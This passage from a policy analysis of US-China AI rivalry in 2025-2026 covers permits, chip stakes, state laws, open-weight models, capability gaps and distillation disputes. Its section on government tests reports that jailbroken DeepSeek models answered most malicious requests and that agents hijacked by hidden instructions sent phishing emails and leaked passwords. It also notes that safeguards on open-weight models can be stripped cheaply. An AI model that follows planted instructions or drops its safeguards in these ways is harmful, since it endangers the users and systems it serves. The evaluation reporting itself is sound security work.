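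In August 2026 the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) set a more modest military goal. It called for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only for "competitive advantage" in AI and autonomous systems. It also argued for leading as a defensive measure, because nobody knows how soon or how much AI will change the balance of power, and a country at the frontier is less likely to be surprised.

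### Permits, land and electricity

The American advantage in compute depends on building data centres quickly, and a large one can use as much power as a city. The administration claimed in the Action Plan that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s. This is an exaggeration, but electricity use barely grew for about 15 years before the AI boom, and utilities were not prepared for a sudden increase.

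Trump signed an order on data-centre permits on the same day as the plan. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises it and two other AI orders. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approve or fund, which can take years. The White House wanted new "categorical exclusions", which let an agency skip the detailed study for a type of project that normally has little effect. It also proposed a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act and wider use of a scheme that gives large projects a coordinated federal timetable. Agencies with spare land were to offer sites, and the Energy Department chose four of its own in July 2025, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

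The measures on power included keeping old plants open and getting more from existing lines. From May 2025 the Energy Department used emergency powers to keep a Michigan coal plant running past its planned closing date. For new supply, the plan favoured "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on when needed, and named geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion. It did not name solar or wind, although solar panels and batteries made up most of the capacity American companies planned to add in 2025. New reactors take many years to build, and no commercial fusion plant existed. The administration thus gave the least encouragement to some of the sources that could be ready soonest.

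Faster federal permits also have a limited effect, because many data centres stand on private land and need few federal approvals. Local governments decide on zoning, and state regulators and regional grid operators handle much of the process of connecting a site to the grid.

### Shares in chipmakers and the Genesis Mission

Vance promised in Paris that the most powerful AI systems would run on chips designed and manufactured in America. TSMC was making most of the chips for these systems in Taiwan, which China claims. Biden had responded to this dependence with the CHIPS Act of 2022, which gave companies grants for building factories in the United States, but the Trump administration wanted something in return for the money.

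In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, the largest American chip manufacturer, for $8.9 billion. Most of this was grant money that Intel had already been awarded but not yet received. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors in most cases. It also received the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority control of its factories, which made selling them less attractive. In December the Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for the kind of lithography machine that only ASML makes.

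Public money may preserve a second source of advanced chips in case of a war over Taiwan. It doesn't solve Intel's main problem, which was that few outside companies had trusted it to make their best chips. The government's stake in Intel also weakens the claim that American AI is private and market-led. The government licenses exports by Nvidia and AMD, which both compete with Intel, and officials who want a good return on the stake have a reason to favour Intel.

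The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is a programme to use AI in government science. The Energy Department is connecting its national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud services and federal datasets in a system called the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers are to train scientific models on the data and have AI agents propose and run experiments. The order asked the department to choose at least 20 problems, in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology, and to show the platform working on one of them within 270 days. The government holds decades of experimental data that no company can buy, so the programme could give American developers an advantage that is harder to copy than a model. It could also speed up work on chips and energy.

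Chinese scholars see these measures as a turn towards state direction. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes three steps. Trump first removed Biden's rules, then used the Action Plan and the Genesis Mission to steer resources, and in 2026 began to intervene in companies' decisions. The paper's main example is a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal court blocked the label. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 then required national security contracts to prevent any supplier from disabling or materially changing an AI system without the government's approval. The paper concludes, it seems correctly, that light regulation continued for most business while the state's role in security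 grew.

### State AI laws and local votes

Companies have argued that fifty different sets of state rules would slow them down, and that small firms could least afford the lawyers. The administration's Action Plan proposed to keep federal AI money from states with burdensome rules but promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". A few weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

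Trump went further in an executive order of 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force models to give false answers. It also directed the White House to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules.

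An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force had to persuade judges that a law conflicted with the Constitution or with existing federal law. Only Congress could set a general national rule. The threat to funding probably had a more immediate effect, since state legislators could weigh a new AI bill against the risk of losing money for rural internet.

The order exempted several subjects from the proposed federal override, including child safety and most state and local rules on data-centre construction. That leaves local opponents of data centres with real power, and local votes went against the industry in November 2026. Federal categorical exclusions do not help a developer in a town that has voted against its project.

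Some of the administration's other policies make the lead harder to keep. American Global Strategies is a consultancy co-founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien. Its paper *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* supports the Action Plan but warns that the United States is "badly losing the talent war". The paper recommends making it easier for foreign researchers to study and stay in the country. The administration's National Security Strategy, however, rejects the search for "global talent" as a reason to open the American labour market.

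### The case for treating AI as a race

The argument for racing starts with how widely AI could be used. American Global Strategies compares it with nuclear weapons and electricity, and expects it to affect economic output, intelligence and war at the same time. A commander can strike first by combining satellite and sensor data faster than the enemy. A country that falls behind may have to buy its AI from a rival that can cut it off. Vance expressed this fear when he warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

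Supporters also expect early adoption to last, because a ministry that builds its records and staff training around one country's systems will find it expensive to switch. On this view, a few years of cheap, good Chinese models may be enough to win a long-term customer.

People who accept that the United States is in an AI race with China still disagree about policy. American Global Strategies calls the race "a marathon, not a sprint" and argues that controls on general-purpose AI may no longer be useful, because they push China to develop substitutes. Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead, but thinks the controls are the best way to do it.

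### Different ends

China may not be pursuing the same goal in AI as the United States, as Chan's testimony suggested. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) recounts what an expert from a leading Chinese university said at a meeting in Tokyo. According to the expert, hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese companies were competing to sell products with immediate uses, especially in robotics and manufacturing. The expert said China had some interest in AGI, but that this interest was not driving Communist Party policy or most investment. Kulacki, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thought American leaders were pursuing a hypothetical superintelligence that China did not much care about.

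In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, also argued that the United States and China were competing in several fields rather than one. He expected "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies sold the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology abroad and put AI into factories and infrastructure. He thought Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China made this more likely.

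The claim about Chinese aims is only partly convincing. One expert's account of party policy is weak evidence, and it does not describe the companies closest to the frontier. DeepSeek says it is pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive announced in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. A country can also gain a military advantage from technology it developed for its factories.

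This reply does not refute Kahl's argument, which is about results rather than intentions. Kahl also did not advise the United States to stop competing. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (July 2025), he and Mitre had counted at least five separate AI races with China. Supporters of the single-race view need to show that a lead in the best models would carry over into the other fields. It might, if very capable AI could design better robots and run the factories that make them. But if factories, skilled workers and power plants remain the bottleneck, China could stay ahead in physical AI with slightly worse models.

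### No finish line

The Action Plan's introduction compares AI with the space race. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the space race had a clear end, when Americans stood on the Moon, but AI has none. A military lead would last only until the rival caught up. To make it permanent, the leading country would have to conquer its rival or cripple the rival's ability to do research.

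Arbel and Tokson also argue that when the leading country moves faster, it can help the country behind. OpenAI kept o1's methods secret, but its release showed that reasoning models worked, so other laboratories knew where to put their effort. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Developers also learn from published papers and from staff who change employers. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technical leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and practical skill, which are harder to copy than ideas. By their own reasoning, the American lead in chips should last longer than the lead in models, and they agree that chip design, data centres and power are the most likely route to a lasting advantage.

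A lead of a few months in AI can be valuable even if it is temporary and the race has no end, as it was in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic gave it first to selected organisations, which could repair their systems before comparable models became common. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, it might have given China's intelligence services that head start instead.

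If each generation of AI models speeds up the design of the next, a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns to research usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would still limit progress. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute in Sydney, is also sceptical of a single decisive breakthrough. He prefers the goal of "winning the AI future", by which he means building power plants, reviving manufacturing and getting companies to use the technology. The case for racing depends most on whether self-improvement compounds, which nobody can settle yet. If it does, even a few months' lead could be decisive; otherwise the United States has time to test systems and write rules.

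### China as a reason to avoid rules

American technology companies used competition with China as an argument against regulation well before the current boom. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, collected examples in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 an industry lobby group warned that antitrust bills would harm national security, and twelve former security officials made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the big technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce used the same argument against a federal privacy bill.

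In 2025, competition with China again became an argument against regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations", and advertisements for the moratorium on state AI laws warned against letting China get the upper hand. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar argument about weapons, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment" between AI and its users.

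Both sides may take dangerous risks because each expects the other to. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, warned in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the perception of a race would lead countries to deploy unsafe systems, and that this was a bigger threat than falling behind. Arbel and Tokson add that each government sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more.

The companies' argument could be right even though it serves their interests. Complying with rules costs money, and a badly written law could delay a useful product without making anyone safer. But the comparison with China is weak support for having few rules, because China regulates its own industry. Beijing has taken antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent and passed data protection laws, and it requires companies to register many public AI services and label AI-generated content. Some of these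 rules serve censorship, and enforcement may be uneven, but Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier while following them. A proposed American rule should therefore be judged on its own benefits and drawbacks, including any measurable delay.

### Trump's answer on slowing down

By September 2026 some leaders of the industry were asking for a slower pace. Amodei called for one, but said democratic countries should slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. On 13 September reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation. He said the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that whoever wins the AI race "wins". He called the critics "very negative forces", and said guardrails were the solution and the dangers they described would not happen. Chen (2026) took these remarks from Reuters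 in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The next day, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei's proposal by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told Chen that Washington's concern with containing China was pushing safety aside, and that AI governance should not lock in existing advantages. The second point is a reasonable objection to a slowdown designed to keep one country ahead, and China has little reason to accept a pause on those terms.

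China's government competes too, though its officials present the race as an American idea. In 2017 it adopted a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Both governments say they are open to some restraint. The August 2026 American strategy allows for "cooperative mutual restraint" where an arms race would give neither side a worthwhile advantage. Its examples are the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space, and it does not extend the idea to AI.

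## Open-weight models and the dispute over copying, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek-R1, whose release set off Nvidia's record stock-market loss, was free to download, as were most of the strong Chinese models that followed. By September 2026, twelve Chinese organisations had trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters, and all twelve had published the weights of at least one such model, according to *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, some of them Hugging Face staff. Only two of the six American developers with models that large had done the same. The US government encouraged American companies to publish more and accused Chinese companies of building their models by copying.

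### Why a company gives its model away

A company that publishes a model's weights loses some potential usage fees, but the model can reach customers the company lacks the servers to supply. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights that month, which would let other organisations host the model, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explained.

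Wide adoption matters more to Chinese firms than to American ones. A laboratory short of chips can't serve many more paying customers however good its model is, so it loses few sales by publishing the weights. It also gains foreign users who would never send their data to a server in China but will run a Chinese model on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic have the compute to serve paying customers abroad, so they would lose sales by publishing their weights.

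A second benefit is that outsiders improve the model for free. They compress it to fit smaller machines, retrain it on their own language or fix its faults. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, described a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to faster improvement and then to more adoption. The developer benefits directly only from changes that users publish, and many companies keep theirs private.

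Some developers can also use free models to attract customers for their other products. Alibaba is China's largest cloud company, and a customer that starts with its free Qwen models may later rent its servers. Amazon and Microsoft have the same reason to like open-weight models. DeepSeek and Moonshot have much less of this incentive because they have no large cloud business.

Free models also push down rivals' prices, since few customers will pay much for work that a free model does nearly as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Better chips and software must account for part of that drop. Lower prices hurt American laboratories more, because they have more revenue to lose and larger data centres to pay for.

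Chinese companies still need revenue, and by the second half of 2026 they were giving away a little less. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. It charged $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). DeepSeek raised its output prices in August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

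The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, saw these changes as the second phase of a state plan. It cited an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State investment funds and subsidised compute also help the companies bear heavy losses. But a Chinese laboratory short of compute would have good reasons to publish its weights even without being told to, so publishing them is not by itself evidence of a plan to make foreigners dependent.

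Open-weight models are also less open than ordinary open-source software. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Users can change these models but cannot rebuild them or fully check what they learned.

### The Chinese releases and the American reply

Until 2025 the best-known open-weight models were American, especially Meta's Llama family. Alibaba then gained ground with Qwen, which comes in many sizes. DeepSeek followed R1 with V3.1 in 2025 and V4 Pro in April 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025.

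Z.ai, which Tsinghua University researchers founded as Zhipu in 2019, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Kimi K3 arrived a month later with about 2.8 trillion parameters. When K3.1 Pro appeared in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

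The Trump administration's Action Plan of July 2025 treated open-weight models as strategically valuable because they could become global standards in business and research. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers. Federal agencies were to help start-ups and universities get computing power and encourage small businesses to use open models, but the plan didn't provide the money to train a frontier model.

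Two weeks later, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Willison (2025) quoted Artificial Analysis's verdict that the larger one was the most intelligent American open-weight model but ranked behind DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. However, it was much smaller than either and could run on a single H100 chip, so many more organisations could afford to use it.

Sixteen months later, in November 2026, the House committees concluded that the United States still had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. Ergo became the best American open-weight model when Amazon published its weights on 1 December, but it was still behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

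### What downloads can and cannot measure

Chinese models lead in total downloads on Hugging Face. In March 2026, Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, the largest such family on the site. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to CAISI, though from a low starting point.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily attract more downloads. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% of the downloads gpt-oss had at the same point, although Kimi scored higher on nearly all the tests. Model size probably explains much of this gap. Hobbyists and small firms can run gpt-oss on one good machine, while Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters and needs a rack of expensive chips.

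Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. An automated system that fetches the same file every night adds to the total, while a cloud company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Counts of derived models include compressed copies and abandoned experiments. Closed models don't appear in either count. Some use of Chinese models also goes unnoticed, since a company can download one, adapt it and sell it inside a product under another name.

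Data from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to the model they choose, come closer to measuring use. According to Mozilla's analysis, eight of the service's ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. DeepSeek overtook Google that month as the company receiving the most requests. But users of such services tend to compare prices and switch often, and large firms usually buy directly from a model developer or cloud company.

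Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed models, which Mozilla blamed more on poor tools for running them than on their quality.

### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure the capability gap between open-weight and closed models in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Amazon's Ergo 323, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level, and 177 days since Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's.

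CAISI uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and it estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task that best fit the results under this formula:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then rescales the abilities so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. In the spring of 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260:

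10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI put the lag at eight months because V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

Epoch AI has its own index of general capability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also tracks cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

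| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | about 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
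| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Leading open models | 6 to 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro only about two months behind, but CAISI included tasks that developers had never seen. On one of these, moving software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident. The three-month figure for Kimi may therefore be too low.

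The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights, and it fell another 29 days behind only because time passed. There is no clear trend in Raschka's figures. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. The British institute, however, found that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed somewhat after standing at between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025.

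The hacking results can also change quickly. In July 2026 American and British government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. By December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was level with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and the network had no human defenders. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June to selected users because of its hacking ability and still controls who may use it, but anyone can download Kimi.

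None of these figures measures the full gap between the two countries, because they compare open models with closed ones and American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. A lag in months also doesn't show whether the better model is worth paying for. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes a market in which open models make each task cheap once they can do it, while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks. A hospital that wants to summarise records, for example, may not mind using a model that is several months behind.

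### Tests for censorship and security

The Action Plan required CAISI to study Chinese models for capability, security and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Its first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents running on it were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in their work. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

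These results matter a great deal to a bank that wants to offer its customers a chatbot, but less for deliberate misuse. The House committees estimate that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars of compute. Later Chinese models did better on some of these tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, though it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models and would help develop cyberattacks.

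On censorship, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. It also tested Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. Its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A business in Mexico or Egypt might therefore rarely notice the censorship, while a Chinese-speaking user in Singapore would encounter much more of it.

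CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to want independent tests, but CAISI also published findings favorable to Chinese models. It reported that Kimi was hardly censored in English, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

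By August 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, asked Lutnick why, and asked about the removal of one CAISI head after four days and the resignation of another after three months. The missing results are not evidence that censorship had decreased. CAISI's tests cannot show how a model behaves after retraining, or rule out a hidden behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions.

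### How distillation works

In distillation, developers call the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from its outputs the student. If the teacher is a closed model, a developer generally proceeds like this:

1. It collects a large number of prompts for the skill it wants, such as fixing faults in software.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher through the API and records the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher displays.
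3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the result of a calculation.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.
5. It tests the student and writes new prompts for the tasks on which it is still weak.

In the fourth step the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it)

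The loss falls as the student assigns a higher probability to each token the teacher generated. Training this way never gives the student the teacher's weights, so it differs from stealing a model. It is also cheap, since a billion tokens of answers cost $10,000 at $10 per million tokens.

Developers regularly distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling another developer's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and neither sells its services in China, so a Chinese laboratory would usually need a middleman or a false account to get access. Breaking a company's terms isn't necessarily a crime, although using fraudulent accounts may be.

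### The allegations and the July letter

A House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably built R1 by unlawfully distilling OpenAI's models, and Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, repeated this finding in testimony to Congress. DeepSeek's researchers denied the allegation when they published their method in *Nature* in September 2025, but acknowledged that the web pages in their training data contained text from other companies' models, as most web data from recent years does.

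In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The White House took up the issue in April, when Kratsios accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns and said copying could strip out guardrails that keep a model neutral, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

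The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. Scholars at Fudan University saw this as a way to extend a domestic policy abroad, and expected later American controls to target models and algorithms more directly. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already rejected the accusations and said that China "attaches great importance" to intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

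The dispute escalated when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July. Moonshot claimed the model performed close to the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tests, and the White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic. A week later, SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* described the allegations against Moonshot as still unresolved. Officials discussed restricting open-weight models.

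Dozens of American technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier, while reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They admitted that modified copies are hard to trace. They asked officials to distinguish distillation as a normal technique from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", and to address those efforts through targeted laws and contracts.

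According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 signatories by early August. Nvidia was among the first to sign, and OpenAI and Google joined later. Anthropic, which had accused Moonshot of copying its models, did not sign.

Signatories other than Microsoft also had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and many smaller firms build their products on free models. One of these firms, the delivery company DoorDash, was among the three businesses the House committees questioned about using Chinese models. OpenAI's position was less consistent. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had recently warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". The government had decided against a ban by September, according to Mozilla.

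### The September advisory and China's defence

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. They also listed the models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted.

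The agencies went further than earlier accusers in two ways. They judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, in a passage that CyberScoop quoted.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The method is standard, as the American companies also said in their letter, but that doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts and broken terms. A better reply is that American laboratories trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing without asking, and paid some authors only after they sued. A buyer in a third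 country may find it hard to see why that training counts as innovation while distillation counts as theft.

The Reuters journalists also reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. These findings are valuable because they come from Chinese sources rather than from what American companies or spies say they detected. They are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but they can't show how much it improved the models.

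### How much copying explains

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House committees said that "much" of China's apparent progress depended on it. Jernite and colleagues were sceptical, because the American companies' own figures showed very modest access, especially by DeepSeek.

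A rough calculation supports them on DeepSeek. If each of its 150,000 exchanges with Claude contained 10,000 tokens, which is generous, the total would be:

150,000 × 10,000 = 1.5 billion tokens

That is about a ten-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. A company could not have built a large model's general knowledge from so little text, so it had to do that part of the training itself.

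A small amount of good data can make a large difference in the last stages of training. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it greatly improved the reasoning of several Qwen and Llama models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax's 13 million are well above that number, while DeepSeek's 150,000 are below it, though DeepSeek may also have used other American models. Distillation could therefore explain a good deal of what some Chinese models can do in coding or as agents, but much less of their underlying knowledge or their efficient designs.

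The lag of several months between American and Chinese models is consistent with copying, since a model's output cannot be used for training before the model exists. It is equally consistent with ordinary competition, since laboratories also learn from their rivals' releases, as Arbel and Tokson argued. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of two versions of the same model, one of them trained without the output of American models, but only the Chinese companies could make that comparison.

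If distillation accounts for a large part of Chinese progress, it could undercut the chip controls by reducing the need for the compute they deny, as Reuters pointed out. American laboratories could respond by checking customers' identities, hiding their models' reasoning and limiting suspicious accounts, but each measure would also make American AI a little less convenient for honest foreign customers.

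### Possible limits from Beijing

In June and July 2026, Chinese officials were considering controls of their own. Three people told Reuters that the commerce ministry had held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. They had not settled the scope of any limits, which might cover only future models.

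The officials' concerns resembled those in Washington. They worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software, and they wanted to keep valuable technology in China. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to register them, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay closed or inside China.

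On 17 July President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage openness and sharing. Many observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi then turned to security and control, and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these with openness. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's best open model, in November, so any restriction had not kept it from foreigners.

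A ban on future releases would not take away models already downloaded. But a ministry in Kenya that relied on Qwen would get no more improvements from China, and at the current pace a model falls well behind within a year. CNAS (2026) argued that wide use of Chinese systems gives Beijing leverage even if nobody there acts on it, and most of that leverage probably comes from control over the next release.

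The three-level proposal would weaken China's offer less than a full ban would. Small and medium-sized models, which are enough for many uses in farming, schools and local government, would stay free. Countries that wanted the best Chinese model would have to pay for access and accept Beijing's conditions, much as buyers of the best American models accept Washington's.

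## Applied AI and whose systems the world uses, 2025 to 2026

Clinics and schools often don't need the best model, so a country can gain a great deal from AI it didn't invent. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed a theory of national power based on this kind of ordinary use.

### Ding's argument

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other technologies. Ding looks for the country that spreads such a technology furthest through its own economy, because productivity rises only when ordinary firms change how they work. Strategists usually look instead for the country that invents the technology or dominates the industry producing it. Spreading it through an economy takes decades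 and depends more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant scientists.

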